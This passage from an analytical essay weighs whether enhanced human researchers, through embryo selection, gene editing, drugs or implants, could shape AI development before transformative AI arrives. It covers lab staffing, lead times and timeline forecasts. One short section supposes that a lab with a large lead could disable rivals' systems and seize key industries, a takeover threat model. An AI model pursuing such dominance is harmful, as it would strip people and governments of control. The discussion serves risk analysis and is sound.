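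Separate AI developers have also reached similar results within days or months of each other. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each scoring 35 out of 42 points. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, four months after OpenAI announced its first model of that kind, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

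Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail proprietary ones. For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates for 2026 are a little longer. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

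These gaps measure how quickly others can follow, not how quickly they would have got there alone, so they are weak evidence that being first is almost worthless. Bell and Gray worked on the telephone independently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers already knew from OpenAI's announcement that long reasoning worked, and that knowledge alone was enough to guide their research.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much of China's progress depends on following the United States. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. The laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, buy last year's training data cheaply and copy methods that others have paid to test. ChinaTalk puts China about six or seven months behind now, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow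 the United States. The larger figure rests mainly on one calculation of how long a lead the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in computing power should produce, and there is limited evidence on how much copying helps.

Still, the correction is probably in the right direction, and it applies to researchers as well as countries. If every American laboratory had stayed out of the field, transformative AI might come a year or more later. If only one had stayed out, its American rivals would probably have filled the gap in less time, and the absence of one ordinary researcher would be hard to detect. An enhanced researcher would have to contribute as much as a whole laboratory to change the date of transformative AI by months.

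### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Replaceability became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In October Bengio published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

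Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that insiders have. He rejects the arguments that America must get there before China and that each company must get there before the others because only it can be trusted. He thinks no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely. He quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen anyway and had decided that the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio wants such people to join independent projects like LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

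Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. By contrast, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains its author's decision to join the company and help design the character of its model, Claude. Someone in that job might change what form a system takes without changing when it arrives.

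Employees who say "if I left, someone else would do my job" are making Merton's argument about themselves. Economists would put a number on it using supply and demand. When one person quits, pay rises slightly, which attracts some new people and leads companies to do without others. Let d be the percentage by which companies cut hiring when pay rises by 1 per cent, and s the percentage by which the supply of qualified people grows. The total number employed then falls by

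d / (d + s)

of a person. If d is 0.5 and s is 2, each resignation removes a fifth of a researcher from the industry. If the skill is so rare that s is only 0.1, it removes more than four-fifths. The same formula works in reverse for additions. A new enhanced researcher with ordinary skills would mostly displace somebody else, but one with abilities that nobody else had would be almost a pure addition.

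The argument doesn't clearly favour staying. A safety researcher who is easy to replace can leave with little damage to the company's safety work and do something useful elsewhere. Losing one who is hard to replace could be a serious loss for safety, and the successor might care less about the problem. For capabilities researchers, who work on making models more powerful, being hard to replace is instead a reason to leave, because their departure does more to slow the race. Bengio's advice is therefore easiest to defend for capabilities researchers and for safety researchers whose jobs others could do equally well.

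His letter also asks a whole group to leave, and a group is harder to replace than any one member. A company that loses one engineer can hire the best remaining applicant, but a company that loses two hundred also has to hire applicants it ranked much lower. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff who object or resign in public have influence partly because companies fear losing talent. Companies would have no reason to fear this if staff were fully replaceable.

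Bengio's position has some tension in it. If competition forces even well-meaning companies to behave alike, a few resignations will not change how they behave. He can answer that this is why he also wants laws that bind every company, and that independent projects escape some of the pressure. But employees also have a financial reason to believe that leaving would be pointless. CBS News' interview with Bengio mentions that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its staff millionaires.

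### When a short lead could matter

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. On this view, even a lead of months could be valuable, because the leader can use that time to work on safety. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better, in which case the leader may never slow down.

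The stronger reason is that a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as progress accelerates. Suppose that two laboratories follow the same path and one is always three months behind. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If AI systems start to do most of the research and capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is more than 8,000 times as capable.

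A laboratory with a large enough lead might be able to disable its rivals' systems, take control of key industries or decide which government to help. It would then have no serious competitors, so competition would no longer filter out any of its choices. The determinist's best argument would therefore fail when it mattered most, and the outcome would depend on the laboratory's values.

Progress may not accelerate like this. A shortage of computing power could hold it back, since new chip factories take years to build. Rivals could steal the leader's model, or governments could intervene. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not make this monopoly permanent. Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up, and the United States had few bombs at first. But it also chose not to attack while it could, and another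 government might have chosen differently.

The first developer could also do something irreversible without dominating anyone, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. Preventing such mistakes at the first laboratory isn't enough if others are close behind. Suppose five laboratories will each build a superintelligence within a few months, and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent. If enhanced researchers run the first laboratory and make no mistakes, the chance falls only to 34 per cent. To reduce it much further, they would have to use their lead to stop the other four laboratories or persuade them to adopt the same precautions.

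## How much enhancement can raise ability

Enhanced researchers would have special influence on AI only if enhancement made them noticeably more capable than the people they replaced. Companies already sell embryo selection to raise ability, and a short formula gives a reasonable estimate of its effect. All stronger methods are still experimental or theoretical, and methods for living adults have very little effect so far.

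### Choosing among embryos

A fertility clinic gives the woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collects the eggs and fertilises them. After five or six days an embryologist takes a few cells from each surviving embryo, freezes the embryos, and sends the cells to a laboratory that reads their DNA. The screening company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

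Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first genetic variant the embryo carries (none, one or two), and b₁ is the tiny difference in test results that was associated with each copy in a large study of adults. Nucleus's intelligence score draws on about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). The clinic transfers the embryo the parents choose and tries the next one if the first fails to implant.

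Compared with picking an embryo at random, the child's IQ should on average be higher by

expected gain = E × r × s

E is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The second number, r, is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, which is about 0.4 for the best current scores. The third, s, is the spread of IQ among siblings. Brothers and sisters vary less than strangers do, with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points instead of 15. For ten embryos the formula therefore gives

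1.54 × 0.4 × 10.6 ≈ 6.5 points

This assumes that all ten embryos could become healthy babies. Adding more embryos helps less and less, because each new one has to beat the best so far:

| Embryos | E | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if the score captured all common variation, on 2014 assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
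| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

The last column follows *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which assumes that geneticists know the exact effect of every common variant. An early study had attributed half of the variation in adult IQ to those variants, so a genetic score based on them would have a correlation of about 0.7 with IQ among siblings. The paper's figure of 11.5 points for ten embryos is therefore an upper limit for that kind of score, not a forecast.

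In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen pooled later studies and found that common variants account for about a third of the variation in measured intelligence, which lowers the limit for ten embryos to about 9 points. Nucleus's own figures imply a similar limit. According to Freedom Bunker, the company says its score captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance and puts the gain from ten embryos at about 7 points. The gain grows with the square root of the variance captured, so a score that captured all of it would add about 9 points. Better scores of this type could therefore add perhaps two points to what parents can already buy. Including rare variants might add more, but they are hard to study because so few people carry each one.

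### The evidence for current scores

Polygenic scores for IQ were much weaker in 2019. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used DNA from 919 young Greek men, paired at random, to simulate embryos. The best score available at the time explained only 4.3 per cent of the variation in the men's test results. Choosing the top-scoring embryo raised predicted IQ by about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. A rough approximation in the paper put the gain from a thousand embryos at only 1.7 times the gain from ten, but the exact figure is about 2.1.

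Their paper also looked at height in 28 real families with nearly ten grown children each. In most families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest, even though scores predicted height much better than they predicted IQ.

The correlation has roughly doubled since then. Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, tested its score on 4,642 pairs of adult siblings in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. The figure corresponding to r was 0.36. But the Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so the results depend partly on luck, which no embryo score could predict. After correcting for this, Herasight got 0.46. It also tested the score on 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 or 10, who had taken ten different tests, and got 0.36 before the correction and 0.41 after.

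The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not a score from a single day. But it assumes that everything the short test measures consistently is general intelligence, and some of it may be a narrower skill at verbal and numerical puzzles. Herasight checked this by estimating general intelligence from several Biobank tests together, and the result hardly changed. Its British result implies a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos without the correction, and the two samples combined imply 7.3 with it.

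Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings, which makes r about 0.44 and the gain about 7.1 points. The company advertises 14 points, which is the gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. This is a strange comparison, because parents who didn't buy the score would get an average embryo, not the worst one.

Both sets of results come from companies with a product to sell. Everyone who wrote Herasight's study works for the company and owns shares in it, and they kept the formula for the score secret. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, but the journal published it. The study also repeats the analysis with a score built from public data, which outsiders can check. Nucleus's figures come from its own white paper.

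Independent opinion is more skeptical. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately predict which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening for any purpose. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* quotes the bioethicist Jim Tabery, who says of such predictions that "the science just isn't there".

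The critics and the companies disagree less about the average gain than they seem to, though. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, used a 2022 study of siblings to argue that selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 points, even with the best possible score of the usual kind. Most of the difference between that and the companies' 7 comes from the correction for noisy tests. Gusev adds that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. For a single family, the gain is smaller than that difference, but over thousands of children the luck in testing would average out and leave any real gain visible.

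The watchdog and the companies can also both be right, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average while often picking the wrong embryo. With a correlation of 0.4, the higher-scoring of two siblings is the cleverer one about 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Karavani and colleagues calculated that if average parents chose the top-scoring of ten embryos, using a score about as good as today's, their child would have a 95 per cent chance of an IQ between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average.

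Few parents have ten good embryos to choose from. A typical cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields about five, and Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many couples get only two or three. Some of those have the wrong number of chromosomes, fail to survive freezing, don't implant or end in miscarriage. When Branwen included these losses, using records from two groups of patients, the expected gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, while the formula then predicted about 3 for ten embryos. If losses reduce the gain by the same proportion today, the typical patient can expect 1 to 1.5 points. A young couple with no fertility problems should do better, especially if they go through several cycles. For comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points.

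Nobody has checked any of this on children born from selected embryos. The first baby whose parents used a polygenic score was born in 2020 and was about six in 2026.

### Siblings and other populations

A company that tests its score on unrelated people will usually overestimate how useful the score is for choosing between embryos, because a score built from data on such people reflects more than the direct effect of a person's genes. Parents who carry variants that help at school pass some of them on, but they also tend to have more money and more books, whichever variants the child inherits. People with similar ancestry also tend to live in the same places and share the same advantages. Embryos of the same couple would grow up in the same home, so the part of the score that reflects the home can't help to choose between them.

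The loss of predictive power varies by trait and by study. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (2025), from King's College London, found that about half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. The loss was smaller for height and weight. Herasight's correlation fell by only about an eighth, from 0.41 to 0.36. Part of the difference may be that the company left data on years of education out of its score because they predict less well within families.

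Researchers can separate the effect of the variants a child inherits from the apparent effect of those the parents carry but didn't pass on. For cognitive ability in UK Biobank, the two unexpectedly pointed in opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.59, and this is still unexplained. Biobank's volunteers are better educated than average, which could distort the result, but when the researchers simulated strong distortion of that kind, it produced less than half of the observed effect. Gusev doesn't think that genes really work in opposite ways in parents and children, and takes the result as a sign of how poorly anyone understands these scores. The sibling comparisons still hold, and they are the right test for choosing embryos, but the result is a reason for caution about whether a gain would carry over to the next generation.

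The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, who were mostly of European descent. Most variants in a score have no effect themselves, but people tend to inherit them along with a nearby variant that does, and these pairings differ between populations. In Herasight's American sample, the score kept 89 per cent of its strength among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian group had only 136 children. If the same ratios hold among siblings, a gain of 6.5 points would shrink to about 4.3 for African American families and 3.8 for East Asian ones. This matters for AI in particular because a large share of AI researchers are Chinese or Indian.

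The scores may also predict less well for later generations. Biobank's volunteers were born between the 1930s and about 1970, and a genetic variant that helped a child in a British school in 1960 might help less in a school where everyone has an AI tutor.

### Ten thousand selected children

The effect on a whole country depends on how many parents take part. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and according to Exame, 2.8 per cent of them, or about 100,000, are conceived by IVF. Suppose that a tenth of those families chose among ten embryos, and their 10,000 children averaged 6.5 points more than they otherwise would have.

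If the parents are average, 14 of the children would have had IQs above 145 without selection, and selection raises that to 51. About 4,900 such children are already born in the country each year, so the programme would increase the number born each year by less than 1 per cent. Among the programme's children, the number with IQs of 160 or above would rise from about one every three years to about two a year, compared with more than a hundred born in the country each year without selection.

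These numbers assume that the gain is the same at every level of ability and that selection leaves the spread at 15 points. But selection narrows the spread slightly, because every family discards its low-scoring embryos, and this alone would cut 51 to about 42. Choosing from five embryos instead of ten would lower it further.

The assumption about parents matters more, and it changes the estimate in the opposite direction. Couples who pay thousands of dollars for an intelligence score are unlikely to be average. If their children would have averaged 115 without selection, about 230 of the 10,000 would have passed 145 anyway, and the same 6.5 points would raise that to about 590. Selection would then add around 360 very able children a year instead of 37. That is still only 7 per cent of the number born without selection, but if many of them had parents in the technology industry, a sizeable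 share might work on AI.

The gain can sound more impressive when stated as one family's odds. An increase of 6.5 IQ points nearly triples an average couple's chance of having a child with an IQ above 135, but only from about 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Hsu, who thinks people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT.

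### Eggs from other cells

Choosing among ten embryos cannot achieve Benson-Tilsen's "strong" amplification of 30 to 50 points, however good the score. One way to increase the gain is to make more embryos. Sperm are plentiful, so the limit is the number of eggs. Biologists hope to grow eggs from skin or blood cells by first turning the cells back into stem cells, which can multiply and develop into other types, and then guiding those to become eggs. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly treats this as a priority for the field.

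In 2016 a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi bred healthy mouse pups from eggs grown from an adult mouse's tail cells. Human eggs take far longer to mature, and nobody has announced a birth from a laboratory-made one. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got them to shed about half of their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. About 9 per cent of the resulting eggs grew for six days after fertilisation, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. This method uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it might help an infertile woman but wouldn't supply hundreds of embryos to choose from.

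Even hundreds of embryos would not be enough on their own. Branwen suggests that selecting from several hundred could raise ability by one or two standard deviations. With current polygenic scores, the formula gives about 13 IQ points for 500 embryos, a little less than one standard deviation.

### Repeating the selection

Iterated embryo selection gets round the problem by starting again from the winners. Shulman and Bostrom's recipe, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes, has four steps:

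1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to a large one.

If each round gained 6.5 points, five rounds would take about two and a half years and add 32 points. The real total would be lower, because each round reduces the variation left for the next. The markers would also gradually become less correlated with the variants they stand for, so the score would need updating along the way.

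The method would need many donors at the start, because crossing close relatives brings harmful recessive variants together. The children would therefore be less closely related to the couple who raised them. Branwen guesses that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million, an expense that makes sense only if many families share the embryos.

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *New Paper* that iterated selection might be the only method, apart from copying brains into computers, strong enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first. It couldn't tell whether the change would be for better or worse. The first step of iterated selection is now routine, but the second does not yet work in humans, and after a dozen years of progress in mice and lab dishes, nobody knows when it will. Even when it does, someone will have to show that cells that have gone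 through the cycle five times still make healthy children, which is much harder to establish than a single healthy birth.

### Editing and writing DNA

Gene editing seems more direct, since it could give an embryo variants that neither parent has, but the estimated gain is small. Branwen assumes that a typical variant adds 0.2 IQ points and that five edits might be safe in one embryo, for a total of one point. Some variants in a score may also be only markers for nearby variants that affect IQ. Markers work well for choosing an embryo, but editing one does nothing if the variant that matters is next to it. Branwen thinks that as few as one in ten of the variants in a score may be causal, in which case five edits would gain a tenth of a point on average.

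Raising IQ by 30 points would take 150 correct edits if each added 0.2 points, or 1,500 if only one in ten changed a variant that affects intelligence. In 2019 geneticists raised the record for edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, which nobody had predicted. But they were changing many copies of the same repeated sequence, whereas raising intelligence would mean changing hundreds of different places, each with its own risk of damage. He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, targeted only one gene, and his edits varied from cell to cell. Several start-ups now want to edit embryos, but even if they could make one edit reliably, they would still be far from able to make 150.

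The most radical alternative is to build chromosomes from scratch, with the preferred variant at every position. Chemists have already built yeast chromosomes from scratch. Branwen put the price of synthesizing a whole human genome at around $1 billion, and expected it to fall to $10–30 million by about 2035. Synthesis would avoid the limit on the number of edits, but it would still require knowing which variants matter.

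### A hundred standard deviations

Hsu's ceiling of 100 standard deviations assumes that something like this becomes possible. To see where the number comes from, suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that each person has an independent 50% chance of getting the better version of each one. The average person would have 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations.

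The sum is correct, and it shows that nobody alive is close to having every favourable variant. But it assumes that effects keep adding up in the same way however many favourable variants one person has, and geneticists can only check that among people who exist. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the ablest of the world's eight billion people should be a little over 6 standard deviations above average, so more than nine-tenths of Hsu's range lies beyond anyone geneticists could have observed.

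Results from animal and plant breeding give him some support. An experiment that began in Illinois in 1896 raised the oil content of maize from about 5 per cent to around 20, far outside the range of the original plants. Modern broiler chickens grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, but they also have weak legs and failing hearts, because breeders pushed growth past what the rest of the body could support. Brains have their own limits, such as energy use, heat and the size of the birth canal, and some variants that help on their own may do harm together. A gain of two or three standard deviations would stay within the range of people who have lived healthy lives. Beyond six or seven, any estimate rests only on the assumption that the trend stays linear.

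### Drugs for living adults

The best-studied enhancers for adults are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), which is prescribed for attention disorders, and modafinil, which is prescribed for narcolepsy. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21. Methylphenidate's largest effects, about 0.4 standard deviations, were on recall and sustained attention. Dextroamphetamine, another stimulant, had no detectable effect.

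On the scale of an IQ test, 0.12 and 0.21 would be about 2 and 3 points, comparable in size to the gain from embryo selection. However, the drug trials tested single doses on specific tasks, such as remembering a list of words. They don't show that anyone became better at reasoning, and the effect wears off within hours.

In a trial published in 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues used a task more like real work. They gave 40 volunteers methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo on different days and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit. These problems have no simple recipe, so people must search for a good combination. On the drugs, the volunteers worked longer and tried more moves, but they chose their moves less well and their solutions were slightly worse. They took about 50 per cent longer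 with methylphenidate than with the placebo. Those who did best on the placebo tended to decline the most on the drugs.

The trial was small, with forty people, and solving knapsack problems is different from doing research. Modafinil may still help a tired researcher get more done, since it is meant to keep people awake. But the last result is a bad sign for anyone hoping to enhance the top AI researchers, who would presumably be among the high scorers.

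### Stimulation and implants

Brain stimulation has a similar record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of weak direct current in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure. More recent results with alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, are more promising. In 2022 a team at Boston University gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 either real or sham stimulation for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days. Those who got real stimulation remembered more words from a list, and the improvement lasted at least a month. People who started with poorer memories gained the most. This suggests that stimulation restores lost ability, so it would probably help a healthy 30-year-old researcher less.

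Brain implants are further from enhancing healthy people than their publicity implies. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, placed its first device in a paralysed man in January 2024, and about twenty people had joined its trials by early 2026. The device has about a thousand electrodes and lets people move a cursor by thinking about it. Other groups have decoded words from the brain signals of people who cannot speak, in one case at 62 words a minute, under half the speed of ordinary conversation. This is a huge improvement for the patients, but a healthy person with a keyboard would gain nothing from it.

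Some researchers have tried to improve thinking directly. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from electrodes that epilepsy patients already had in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They identified the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering and played them back while the patients studied new pictures. The patients' memory improved by about 35 per cent over their own baseline. But many people with epilepsy have impaired memory, and nobody has tried this in healthy volunteers because it would require brain surgery they don't need.

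In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think, type, speak and play games at only about 10 bits a second, even though their senses take in around a billion. If that is roughly right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and most of the capacity of a faster connection to computers would go unused. Musk, by contrast, has argued that the slow connection is the main bottleneck, and that a faster one would let people keep up with AI.

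## Whether enhanced researchers could be ready in time

A drug or an implant could in principle make a researcher smarter within a year, but none so far makes healthy adults much smarter. The stronger methods start with embryos, so biologists have to make them work, parents have to use them, and the children have to grow up. More money could considerably speed up the biologists' work, but there is no known way to make the children grow up faster.

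### The calendar

The first child from an embryo chosen by polygenic screening was born in 2020, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that the parents had used the score to avoid disease rather than to raise intelligence. In October 2024, the Guardian reported that the American startup Heliospect Genomics had offered IQ predictions to more than a dozen couples. The oldest children chosen for intelligence were therefore probably born around 2024.

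A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* thought an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen preferred 15 to 20, because von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Young people can contribute to AI too. Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate intern at Google when he helped write the transformer paper. But Altman was 30 when OpenAI began, and Amodei was in his late thirties when he co-founded Anthropic. So 20 to 25 years is a fair estimate of the time needed to contribute to the field, but a low estimate of the time needed to lead it.

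The children already born can expect a gain of a few IQ points at most. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to solve the technical problems with strong methods in 5 or 10 years. He adds that regulation would cause delays and that few parents would use the methods at first. The money is mostly hypothetical, though Benson-Tilsen's *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) invited scientists to apply for grants in this area.

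The reader Benson-Tilsen was answering expected the whole process to take about 50 years, but admitted this was a wild guess. The reader thought a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tried for gains of 20 or 30 points. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* argues that such a trial is probably unnecessary, because billions of living people already show what the genetic variants do, and scientists can test most of the stem cell work in animals. Regulators might accept part of this argument, but they would probably still want to see some healthy children, if not healthy adults, before approving cells that had gone through several rounds of selection in a dish.

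The industrial-scale programme that Beren Millidge describes would take longer. He estimates a total of 40 to 50 years or more: 15 to 30 to develop the programme, at least 20 for the children to grow up, and some more for them to solve anything. The first two stages alone add up to between 35 and 50 years, so the full range is slightly wider than his total suggests.

The table below turns these estimates into dates, allowing a year for pregnancy and assuming that Benson-Tilsen's money arrived in 2026.

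| Children | Born | Aged 20 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First chosen with a polygenic score, for health | 2020 | 2040–2045 |
| First chosen for predicted intelligence | about 2024 | about 2044–2049 |
| First from strong methods, with heavy funding | 2032–2037 | 2052–2062 |
| First from Millidge's full programme | 2041–2056 | 2061–2081 |

AI might speed up the biology, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But even if it cut Millidge's 15 to 30 years by 90%, the enhanced children would not start work until about 2050.

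### The pace of AI in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside study of how fast AI is improving at Anthropic, for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of test results since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

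METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other caveats. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

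The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that, by a naive extrapolation, AI that can improve itself without human help is less than a year away.

When AI improves faster, more progress happens before enhanced children grow up, just as it would if childhood were longer. If models keep improving at twice their former rate, they will improve as much in a child's first 20 years as they would have in 40 years at the old rate.

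### Which forecasts leave room

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of the industry's leaders, shortened his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports. For AI research, he thinks this could take a couple of years or even a couple of months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

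Amodei told Patel much the same in February, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years and gave it a 90 per cent chance within ten years, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei sells AI, so he has a reason to sound confident, although he has also asked the industry to slow down.

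Others expect a longer wait. Wiblin reports that Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, though Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

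Benson-Tilsen is the outlier. In an older post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he put the median date for AGI at around 2075 and gave only a 3 to 10 per cent chance of it arriving in the following 10 to 15 years. He seems to have shortened his timeline somewhat since, because he later assumed a "substantial probability" of AGI within 10 years.

These forecasts are for different milestones, so the comparison below is rough. The last three columns show how old selected children would be on each date.

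| Forecast | Date | Born 2020 | Born 2024 | Strong methods, born 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel: AI equals the best experts in every field | 2030 | 10 | 6 | not yet born |
| Amodei: data centre of geniuses, 90% likely by then | 2036 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Ord: transformative AI, median | 2038 | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| Erdil: full automation, median | 2040 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Benson-Tilsen: AGI, median | 2075 | 55 | 51 | 43 |

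Only Benson-Tilsen's median is late enough for a strongly enhanced generation to be ready in time. Erdil is among the more cautious of the other forecasters, and at his median date the oldest child in the table would be a 20-year-old whose parents had screened for disease.

Benson-Tilsen's main argument for a long wait is that current models mostly copy skills that humans have already worked out and written down. They need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and are worse at inventing useful concepts. He also doubts that AI assistance changes much, because writing code was never what held back the most important research. The METR study partly supports him. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises it as finding that AI can't yet make the most important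 contributions to model training on its own. But progress roughly doubled anyway, and models have proved theorems that no human had proved, which is hard to describe as copying. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof.

### The chance that AI takes longer

A median of 2040 still leaves a 50 per cent chance of a later date. The *FAQ* estimates what that chance is worth by supposing that AGI has the same probability, h, of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after n years is then

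(1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 5 per cent, the median is a little under 14 years away, close to Erdil's date. The chance of reaching 2052 without AGI is about 26 per cent, and of reaching 2062 about 16 per cent. If h is 10 per cent, the median falls in about 2033, and those chances drop to 6 and 2 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen expects that if enhancement produced results in 40 years instead of 50, the risk would fall by about one percentage point. The same formula gives that reduction if h is 10 per cent, and a reduction of about 5 points if h is 5 per cent.

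This is generous to enhancement because it assumes the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the 5 points would become 1. The yearly probability may also not be constant. If AI research keeps speeding up, most of the danger falls in the next few years and much less in the 2050s.

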